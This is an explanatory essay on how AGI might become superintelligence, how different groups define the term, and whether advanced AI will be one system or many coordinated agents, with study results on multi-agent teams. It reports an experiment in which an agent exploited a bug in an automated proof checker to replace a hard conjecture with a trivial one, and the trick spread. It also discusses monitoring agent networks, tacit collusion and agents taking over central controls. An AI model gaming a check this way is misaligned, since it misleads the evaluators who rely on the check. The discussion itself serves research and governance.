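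Another route is a new kind of algorithm, which is almost impossible to forecast. A third is that large groups of AGIs could become superintelligent together, even if no single member is. The last is *recursive improvement*, in which AI helps to create better AI. This is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. AI could design better programs and chips, or produce better training data, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess and Go from its own games. Groups of agents could also specialise and use the resources this saves to grow.

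Recursive improvement could in theory be faster than exponential. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. If instead the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. No physical system can do that, so growth would have to slow, but nobody knows how capable AI would be by then.

The table lists the seven obstacles that Genewein and colleagues consider most plausible.

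| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, and data that AI generates |
| Economics and resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Current training methods can't produce AGI | Additions to these methods, or new ones |
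| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers that developers can copy |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments, and working in groups |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman general ability quickly | AI that helps to create tests and check results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition |

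They treat the size of every obstacle as an open question, but suspect that the growing difficulty of research is a minor one. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. This argument is strong where thinking is the bottleneck but much weaker where researchers have to wait for experiments, and AI research needs large and expensive ones.

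Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed that there is an abstraction barrier, meaning that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts. The paper gives the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. This model seems highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If Lerchner is right, AI could still become superhuman through speed, memory and numbers, but it wouldn't become what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence without a different way of learning.

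The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because no human got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity alone either. It took many people more than two centuries, with new observations along the way. A fair test would let many copies of the model work for a long time, run experiments and build on each other's results.

The evaluation problem has already appeared on a small scale. In an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have wrongly concluded that the agents had become much better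 at mathematics. People could catch the trick because they could recognise a trivial problem, but they may not be able to catch similar tricks in work beyond human understanding.

### What campaigners and companies mean by the word

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have signed, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

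The call for a ban doesn't define superintelligence, but the introduction above it describes leading companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that was slightly better than everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent by the press release's description but not by the introduction's.

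If "all humans" means each human individually, both bars are lower than Genewein and colleagues', and a ban would apply to systems that could beat any single expert but not a large team of experts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says in the press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Regulators would still have to know which systems it covered.

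Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company doesn't explain on its website what the product would be able to do, but Sutskever was more specific in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagined a superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do them all, and Sutskever agreed.

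This ability is much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than to Genewein and colleagues' ASI. On its first day, the 15-year-old would probably not meet OpenAI's charter definition of AGI. Patel pointed out that copies of the model could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned. Even if the model learned each job no faster than a person, the result would be a single model that could do every job, which no human can.

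Meta uses "superintelligence" to describe a product and its purpose. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an assistant that helps them achieve their goals, create things and be better friends. It would run on devices such as glasses that see and hear what the user does. Zuckerberg contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who want a centrally directed superintelligence to automate all valuable work. "Personal" describes who would direct the system, and the letter doesn't specify how capable it must be, so Meta could keep this promise with a very good assistant that was far from ASI.

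Microsoft uses "superintelligence" in two ways. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) first defines it by ability, as AI that goes far beyond AGI, which matches human performance at all tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, then says the company is building a different kind, a "humanist superintelligence" that tends to specialise in particular domains, has limited autonomy and stays under human control. Elsewhere he defines this as advanced AI that remains "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". These conditions concern purpose and control, so a system of modest ability could meet them.

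His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. Genewein and colleagues would classify such a system, like AlphaFold, as superhuman in one field. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute recommends "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in health and energy as the alternative to superintelligence, while Microsoft uses the term "superintelligence" for much the same proposal in the same two fields.

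### Is superintelligence a clearer target than AGI?

Some researchers would rather plan for superintelligence than argue about AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and build a national security plan around it. They argue that if only one country had it, that country could gain an overwhelming military advantage, so rivals would sabotage any project that seemed likely to build it first.

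One of the main problems with AGI is that whether a system qualifies can depend on which people testers compare it with. Superintelligence avoids this problem because a system far better than everyone passes whichever comparison they choose. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point when they say they don't need an exact threshold for either term, as long as the two are far apart.

But "vastly" and "nearly all" are no more precise than "most economically valuable work". Researchers also draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in different places. Genewein and colleagues present Hassabis's Einstein Test as a possible test of superintelligence, although Hassabis expects the same kind of creativity from an AGI.

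Superintelligence is also harder to test for than AGI. To test for AGI, researchers can at least give an AI and a sample of adults the same tasks. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence would require a comparison with 20,000 experts working for ten years, and they admit that benchmarks based on it would be completely impractical. They doubt that people would recognise an ASI if they gave it only everyday tasks.

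A country that wanted to stop a rival would have to act before superintelligence existed, based on signs such as new data centres or rapid progress in automating research. A clear picture of the final system wouldn't help it decide when to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists defining the thresholds for escalation among its "wicked problems", which have no clear criteria for success. Superintelligence may be the better word for the outcome people hope for or fear, but a treaty or law would need a threshold that inspectors could check much earlier.

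### Is intelligence one scale?

Describing machines as "far above" humans suggests a single scale of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence much higher still. Genewein and colleagues base their "continuum of intelligence" on universal intelligence, which is a system's average performance over all computable tasks. They don't use the measure literally, and they accept that two systems with similar scores may be good at very different things.

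*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is how he treats the nature of intelligence. His three forms of superintelligence illustrate the difficulty. *Superintelligence 5* compares intelligence to baking, since a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Speed and numbers are easy to multiply by ten, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for a mind to be ten times better in quality.

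Superintelligence doesn't require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale. The weight testers give to different tasks can change which of two systems ranks higher only if each system is better at some task. A system that scored 95 in mathematics and 80 in diplomacy would beat one that scored 90 and 40 under any weighting. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at every task would be more capable than people even if intelligence had many separate dimensions.

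No system can be far better than humans at *every* task. Many children can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the best possible AI could only draw with them. The accuracy of some forecasts is limited by what anyone can measure. Genewein and colleagues note that the value of art depends on audiences, critics and a changing culture, so people may not agree on what it would mean to be far better than the best human painter. The definitions allow for such exceptions by saying "virtually all" or "nearly all" tasks, but people who disagree about which exceptions matter will disagree about whether a system qualifies.

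Comparing AI with teams of experts, as Genewein and colleagues do, partly solves this problem because it measures very different abilities in the same unit, human effort. If one AI does in a year what takes 20,000 chemists ten years, and another does in a year what takes 20,000 lawyers ten years, the first is as far ahead of people in chemistry as the second is in law. The comparison works for anything people could do with enough time and help. It can't measure how far a quality superintelligence exceeds that, because no amount of human effort would produce the same result.

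Whether abilities lie on a single scale matters more for predictions than for definitions. The claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate assumes that progress in one ability carries over to the others. If AI became superb at writing code but no better at choosing which experiments to run, its progress might soon slow. Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence can eventually produce the others is a reply to this, because a system good enough at some things could work on its own weaknesses. Whether it would succeed depends on obstacles such as the abstraction barrier, which may be hardest to overcome in the areas where the system is weak.

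## Could advanced AI be many coordinated agents rather than one system?

Bostrom treated a collective as one of several forms superintelligence could take. Other researchers think a collective is the most likely form for advanced AI, or the best one to aim for. Their reasons range from how companies develop software to how scientists make discoveries, and they have different kinds of collective in mind.

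### Services instead of an all-purpose agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from what AI companies already do, which is research and develop products that perform tasks such as translating text or recognising images. He calls these tasks services. He expects AI to gradually automate more human tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research. Eventually people could ask for almost any new service and AI would develop it.

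Drexler calls this *Comprehensive AI Services*. In his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he writes that the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. He said at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in 2018 that he wanted a different term because people who say "AGI" mean an AGI agent.

In this picture, nobody has to build an agent that can do everything. If a client wants a system that designs aircraft, development services identify the client's requirements, then build, test and improve the system. The finished system doesn't need to be able to develop AI. AI still improves itself, but through a network of research tools rather than one agent that rewrites its own code.

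Drexler's best example of a system with very broad knowledge but a very narrow goal is a superhuman translator. It would benefit from knowing a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. More knowledge would improve its translations without giving it any reason to seek money or power.

Drexler argues that a group of intelligent services need not have consistent goals, even when every member does. He is responding to the common assumption that a large enough group would behave like one big agent with its own goals. Suppose three services rank designs A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. By majority vote, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it has no favourite. Drexler accepts that some combinations of services could behave like a dangerous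 agent, but he doesn't think this would happen automatically.

Drexler also argues that all-purpose agents would offer no compelling value, since services could do anything such agents could. This is the weakest part of his argument, because somebody who wants an AI to go and earn money with little supervision wants something close to an all-purpose agent, and AI companies now compete to build agents that work alone for hours. Drexler expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. But in his slides he presents the model as partly a recommendation, which could be right even if companies ignore it.

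### A patchwork of specialists

Tomašev and colleagues build on Drexler's idea, but their patchwork consists of agents, and they think it could become an AGI without anyone intending it. They illustrate how agents combine their skills with a financial report:

1. Agent A, the organiser, divides up the job.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
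4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures, taking the market news into account.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

By assumption, none of the four agents could produce the report alone, but what they lack is mostly tools. Agent A might write the whole report itself if it could also search the web and run code, as today's leading agents can. A more convincing patchwork would consist of agents that still needed each other even if they all had the same tools.

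The economic argument is stronger. A specialist model can be the better choice even if it is less accurate than a top model, provided it is cheap enough. Suppose a top model charges 50 cents to process an invoice and a specialist charges 2 cents. On 100,000 invoices, the specialist saves $48,000. If it makes 200 more mistakes, it is still cheaper overall as long as each one costs less than $240 to fix. Tomašev and colleagues add that even if top models become much cheaper, specialists may still be slightly cheaper.

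Somebody also has to connect the specialists, which costs money. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to form few links if these costs stay high. Shared standards lower the costs. For example, the Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents built by different companies communicate. If connecting agents became almost free, the network could grow faster than people could build safeguards for it.

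General ability might then accumulate slowly, skill by skill, or jump when somebody introduces a better organiser, even if none of the other agents has changed. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could form without an organiser if agents could find each other and buy the skills they lacked. They describe AGI in this scenario as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

The main proposed sign that a network of agents has become AGI is that it routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best teams complete, and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also look for a stable group of agents that exchange a lot of information, which might be an "intelligence core".

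Heavy traffic among agents is weak evidence of AGI without evidence of what the agents can do, because a busy group could just as easily be a popular payment service. Researchers who disagree about the criterion for AGI would also disagree about whether a group covers "enough areas to count as general."

### Intelligence as something groups have

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue from history instead of economics. They think the idea of a single giant mind that improves itself is "almost certainly wrong", because even human intelligence is largely collective. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came first from larger social groups, then from language, which let knowledge build up over generations, and then from writing, law and bureaucracy.

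One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. He didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole, so "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could start a group of its own.

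Human history is good evidence that groups can do things no member understands, but weaker evidence about which form AI will take. People had to organise better to become more capable because they couldn't enlarge their brains or copy one person's learning into another. AI developers can enlarge a model and copy what it has learned into another, so they may have less need for many coordinated agents.

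Evans and colleagues also cite their own research suggesting that reasoning models improve their answers by conducting something like a debate between different points of view. That supports the claim that good reasoning is social. But the debate takes place inside one model, so it also suggests that a single system can do this social reasoning on its own. This may explain how Agüera y Arcas can believe both that individual language models are already AGI and that intelligence is plural. The paper describes language models as compressed records of human communication.

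### The argument from diversity

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from teams of AI agents that think in truly different ways. They don't think a debate inside one model is enough. If the model's training data left out some chemical reaction, its internal critics would lack that information too.

They draw their reasons from the history of science. Diverse groups search more widely. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data narrowed down the possible structures of DNA, and Watson and Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used it to work out the double helix. Diverse groups also keep unpopular ideas alive. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers blamed excess acid, but a few kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right.

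The remaining reason is that it is hard for one researcher to be both cautious and bold. A sensible AI trained on the evidence of the late nineteenth century might have concluded that powered flight was hopeless. The Wright brothers could try it anyway while most engineers stuck to safer work, so the community benefited from a risky attempt without committing all its effort to it.

These stories show the value of pursuing several ideas at once, but copies of one model could do some of that too. A company running 1,000 copies could tell 100 of them to assume the leading theory is wrong. It would need different models only if no copy came up with the right alternative, or if all of them misjudged the evidence for it in the same way.

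Singer and Garzino Demo partly accept this, since they describe several levels of diversity. The shallowest comes from chance, when copies of one model choose less likely words and so explore different answers. A deeper level comes from instructions, as when one copy is told to analyse a crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest comes from using models with different training data or basic designs, which are least likely to make the same mistakes.

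### What Hong and Page proved

Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns a problem with many possible answers, one of which is the best. Each solver starts from some answer and improves it until they get stuck. In a group, another member then continues from that answer, and the group stops when nobody can improve it.

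Hong and Page make three main assumptions. No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point. Every answer except the best can be improved by at least one kind of solver. One kind of solver is better on average than all the others. They imagine drawing a large pool of solvers at random, with many copies of each kind. They conclude that, if the pool and the group are both big enough, a randomly chosen group will do better than an equally large group of the best individuals.

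Suppose solver X finds the best answer from eight of ten starting points and gets stuck on the same wrong answer from the other two. Solver Y finds the best answer from only five, but it can get there from X's wrong answer. Running X and then Y will succeed from all ten starting points, whereas ten copies of X will still fail from two.

The proof works similarly. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same solver, so they get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group contains every kind of solver, and the proof assumes that one of them can always improve a wrong answer.

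In a 2014 article, the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. She argued that the corrected version does little more than restate its assumptions, and she objected to using it to draw conclusions about human groups. Singer defended the role of diversity in a 2019 paper, but in another paper that year, he and several colleagues found that the advantage of diverse groups depends on the problem. A group of the best solvers can outperform a diverse group when similar answers tend to have similar values, so that a good answer is a clue to better ones nearby.

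Thompson is right that the theorem proves little. But one of its assumptions, that a team can be made of identical copies of its best member, is realistic for AI even though it isn't for people. A company can easily build a team from ten copies of its best model. If the copies all get stuck in the same place, the company should add a different model, even a weaker one.

The assumption that somebody can always improve a wrong answer is harder to justify. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots. The solvers in the theorem also recognise a better answer whenever they see one, which scientists working on a new theory often can't do. And the theorem doesn't specify how large the group must be, so a developer can't use it to choose between one excellent model and five mediocre ones.

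### Where the supporters of collectives disagree

The proposals have less in common than the word "collective" suggests.

| Proposal | Relation to AGI | Members | Organisation | Role of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Replaces the idea of an AGI agent | Services with limited tasks | Services that coordinate other services | Clients and supervisors |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A form of AGI | Agents below the level of AGI | An organiser or a market | Supervisors, and possibly members |
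| Evans and colleagues | Replaces the idea of a single mind | People and AI agents, including copies | Institutions with defined roles | Members and supervisors |
| Singer and Garzino Demo | A way to reach AGI or superintelligence | Agents that reason differently | Small teams, hierarchies or competing groups | Largely left open |
| Genewein and colleagues | A route from AGI to superintelligence | AGIs, either copies or specialists | A central planner or a market | An open question |

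Some authors want to apply the term "AGI" to the collective itself. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would be a real general intelligence, because much human expertise is also narrow and brittle. It rejects the rival view that intelligence requires finding deep analogies.

*Holos* (2026) describes a lasting society of varied agents and presents it as a practical route to AGI. Drexler would rather drop the idea of an AGI agent. Evans and colleagues doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because people already think in groups.

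The members of an AI collective could be copies or specialists. Genewein and colleagues note that human organisations gain both from working in parallel and from specialising. But in today's AI collectives, the "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, so most of the gains come from working in parallel. People specialise partly because nobody lives long enough to master every trade, so specialising is less necessary for a model that has already learned many.

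Supporters of central organisation and of markets can both point to advantages that AI has over people. In a large company, information passes through layers of managers because no chief executive can talk to 50,000 employees, but an AI chief executive more or less could. In a market, no single agent has to understand the whole operation, since each can learn from prices what others need. Genewein and colleagues expect different situations to favour different arrangements.

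A patchwork AGI is harder to define when the network includes people. If people do all the hard thinking, the network is a company that uses good software. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks.

### The case for one system

The simplest argument for a single system is that general models keep acquiring skills that used to require separate programs. In 2022, a DeepMind team argued that developers could build an agent capable of many tasks by scaling up data, computing power and model size. Since then, individual models have become strong at mathematics, programming, office work and unfamiliar games. A company that builds one general model can also spread the cost over all its customers, while each specialized model needs its own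 data, testing and maintenance.

Drexler's translation example supports this argument too. If knowing history and chemistry helps a system translate, a developer who wants the best translation system has to train it on almost everything. The result may be a general model that someone uses for translation.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove the opposite in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*. They argue that a general model falls into an "average trap". For example, a model might have one adjustable number whose best setting is 0 for one task and 10 for another, with an error equal to the square of the distance from the best setting. A general model has to compromise at 5, with an error of 25 on each task, while two specialists would have no error.

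They also argue that specialists need far less data. In their formula, a general model learning a ten-dimensional problem needs about 10 billion examples to reduce its error to 0.1. Five specialists with two-dimensional tasks need about 2,500 in total, ignoring constants. They acknowledge that adding specialists eventually makes things worse, because it becomes harder to send each task to the right one.

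These results depend on assumptions that favour specialists. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, so it can use different ones for different tasks instead of settling for 5. The data comparison assumes somebody has already divided the problem into simple parts, and that the general model can't discover those parts itself. The analysis of misdirected tasks also assumes skills have little in common. If practice at programming makes a model better at mathematics, a general model has an advantage over separate specialists.

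Many large models already use a compromise called a *mixture of experts*, which sends each piece of text to a few of the model's internal parts. Liao and colleagues count its success as evidence for specialisation. Singer and Garzino Demo don't consider it a team, because the parts train together and share blind spots. Someone who expects a single system could cite it as evidence that one model can get some of the benefits of specialisation without independent agents.

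Even a million agents might amount to one actor if they are copies of the same model, because they would have the same knowledge and tendencies and could share what they learned. Genewein and colleagues describe how a developer could create a workforce from a single model by training one instance as a specialist, making as many copies as needed and stopping them when the work is done.

Sharing a model isn't enough to make agents act as one, however. Two law firms could use copies of the same model on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and the copies would work against each other. Copies act most like a single actor when they also share goals and information, as they might if one company used them all on one project. But even the law firms' copies could have the same hidden flaw, so it would make sense to treat them as one system for some safety purposes.

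### Aligning a model or governing a group

Developers usually align one model at a time, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers. A network of agents from many companies has no single developer who could test it, correct it and decide whether to release it. A long chain of decisions by different agents might cause harm even if each decision looked reasonable on its own.

Evans and colleagues compare today's alignment methods to a parent correcting a child, and doubt these methods can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules, as a court does. A court can function with any qualified judge because everyone knows what a judge may do. The researchers also want AI systems to check each other. For instance, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

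Tomašev and colleagues would confine agents to a controlled market with limited access to the outside world, and require each agent to meet safety standards before entering. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. An agent might have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work, and would lose it if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" could slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous, as they do on stock exchanges.

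Prices could also discourage less dramatic harms. Suppose many agents share a database, and one keeps filling it with text that is 95% redundant, making the other agents' searches slower and less accurate. A fee that rises with redundancy would make that agent pay for the harm it causes.

Such a market has weaknesses. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for certified safety. Isolating agents more thoroughly reduces the useful work they can do. Whoever runs the central controls could abuse them, and a powerful group of agents might take them over.

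Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could watch transactions instead of trying to interpret a model's internal reasoning. This would help only if the transactions revealed what the agents were doing. They themselves note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, by reacting to each other's prices.

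Drexler sees another advantage in a collective, which is that independent systems can check each other for mistakes. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of the plans get past all three, but if they are copies that make identical mistakes, 10% still do. Choosing between copies and independent systems is difficult because copies are easier to coordinate but worse at checking each other.

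The two approaches to safety work best together. Rules would be very hard to enforce in a market full of badly aligned agents, and even good rules would be little use against one system more capable than everyone enforcing them. Evans and colleagues worry that governments will make policy to prevent a single giant mind "that may never exist". But failing to prepare for one could do far more harm than preparing unnecessarily.

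### Why tests of single agents could miss a collective ability

Suppose a dangerous project has four stages, and each of four agents can complete a different one. The agents could complete the project together, but a tester who gives the whole project to each agent separately will see four failures and might conclude that all of them are safe.

Testing teams as well as individuals would help, but there are too many possible teams to test them all. Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 teams of four. The agents may belong to different companies, none of which can test the others' products. A new organiser could make an old team much more capable, so a test result might go out of date even if the agents tested haven't changed. This is why Tomašev and colleagues want to monitor the network continuously.

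*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a theory of what such monitoring might look for. In its model, pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to "go" or "defer". If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that reliably take opposite roles average 4 points per round, compared with 2.5 if they choose independently in the game's mixed equilibrium.

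Agents can learn which role to take from each other's reputations, and acting on a reputation strengthens it. Roles become self-sustaining when the product of four quantities exceeds 1: how long identities last, how well agents interpret signals, how clearly the signals travel, and how strong the shared conventions are. If the product were 1.2, a platform that halved how long identities last would reduce it to 0.6, and roles would no longer be self-sustaining.

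In some versions of the model, roles appear one after another, while in others many appear at once with no obvious warning. Puelma Touzel finds that statistical patterns in the agents' identities can be used to predict which will happen. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulations of a very simple game, and taking turns is far simpler than general intelligence. But the model suggests that safety measures could conflict. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have permanent identities so that people can trace harm to an agent's owner, but in Puelma Touzel's model, longer-lasting identities make it easier for agents to start coordinating on their own.

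## Do teams of agents outperform a single agent?

Researchers can directly test part of the case for coordinated agents by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team. Teams do much better than single agents in some tests and worse by a similar margin in others. The result depends mostly on whether the work splits into separate parts and on how much computation each side gets.

### Where teams gain and where they lose

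Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a broad controlled comparison. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six sets of tasks. The current version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, up from 180 at first. There were five arrangements:

- *Single*: one agent does everything.
- *Independent*: several agents work separately, and their answers go into one document without any comparison or checking.
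- *Centralised*: an organiser divides the work among the other agents and checks what they return.
- *Decentralised*: the agents discuss the task with each other in rounds.
- *Hybrid*: an organiser directs the agents, but they can also talk to each other.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computation, so a team had to share out what a single agent could spend alone.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a centralised team |
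|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Technical work by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

On finance tasks, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, a relative increase of 81%. In the same relative terms, decentralised teams did 6% better than single agents on office work and 9% better on web research. Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse.

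Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study the news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent did its searches one after another and covered less material.

The Minecraft tasks don't split well among agents. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used its computation for messages instead of planning.

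Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the text agents produce as they work, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks across the six sets. Centralised teams failed 53.7% and independent agents 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many as single agents. Checking each other's work does seem to help, but much less than the amplification figures suggest.

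The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents rarely improved the result. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), treats this threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle. Office work was an exception, with decentralised teams still gaining 6% even though single agents solved 62.9% of the tasks. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a team has little room to improve on an agent that already solves 90% of the tasks.

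If the rule holds, a team that helps one generation of models may hinder the next. The strongest models in the study were of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, and their successors can do many of these tasks alone. But there will be harder tasks, and teams could remain useful for those near the limit of what a single agent can do.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on web research, combining stronger and weaker models or models from different companies. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. These results only weakly support the idea that diverse teams do better, though one set of tasks isn't enough to refute it. If all the members of a mixed team get the same 20% of questions wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can raise the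 score above 80%.

### Teamwork or extra computation?

In many studies that find teams outperform a single agent, the team uses more computation. For example, five agents that talk for three rounds produce 15 responses, while the single agent often produces one.

Extra attempts help even if the agents don't communicate. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and the majority answer wins, it will be right about 68% of the time. If five agents debate and also score 68%, they beat the single attempt by eight points, but a majority vote without debate would have done just as well.

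In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on tasks done by typing commands, and let the cost rise with team size. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy improved up to five agents and then fell. When Kim, Gu and colleagues instead held computation constant, their centralised teams did 19% worse than single agents on the same type of task. A customer might happily pay more for the better result, but a test of whether working together makes agents more capable has to give the single agent the same resources.

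Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this by giving the single agent and the team the same number of "thinking tokens", the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, such as finding the birthplace of the architect of a building where an event took place.

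They tried five types of team. In the *sequential* team, a planner divides the question into steps, each agent does one step and passes on its result, and another agent writes the answer. In the *debating* team, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other. In the *roles* team, two agents try to solve the problem, one extracts facts and one looks for pitfalls. The table shows average accuracy.

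| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team | Roles team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Teams lead clearly at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela point out that this is too few for any useful reasoning. Teams may do better at that budget because their members write several answers, which don't count as thinking tokens. From 500 tokens the single agent leads, but by 10,000 it is nearly level with the debating and roles teams. The paper's title therefore fits the sequential team better than the others.

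There were exceptions among individual models. On the harder questions, with a 5,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in a debating team and 41.9% alone. But it scored 45.5% alone when prompted to look for ambiguities before answering. Gemini often stopped thinking well short of that limit, so some of the debating team's lead probably came from using more tokens.

### What gets lost in a hand-over

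Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the message that one team member writes for the next. If the agent writes M using only C, then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y, measured in bits. Summarising or reorganising C can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

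Suppose a meeting was equally likely to have been in Lyon, Nice, Turin or Milan, and a file shows which. One agent reads the file and tells a second agent only that the meeting was in Italy. The file contained two bits of information about the city, and the message contains one. The second agent has to guess between Turin and Milan and will be right half the time, whereas a single agent could have checked the file again.

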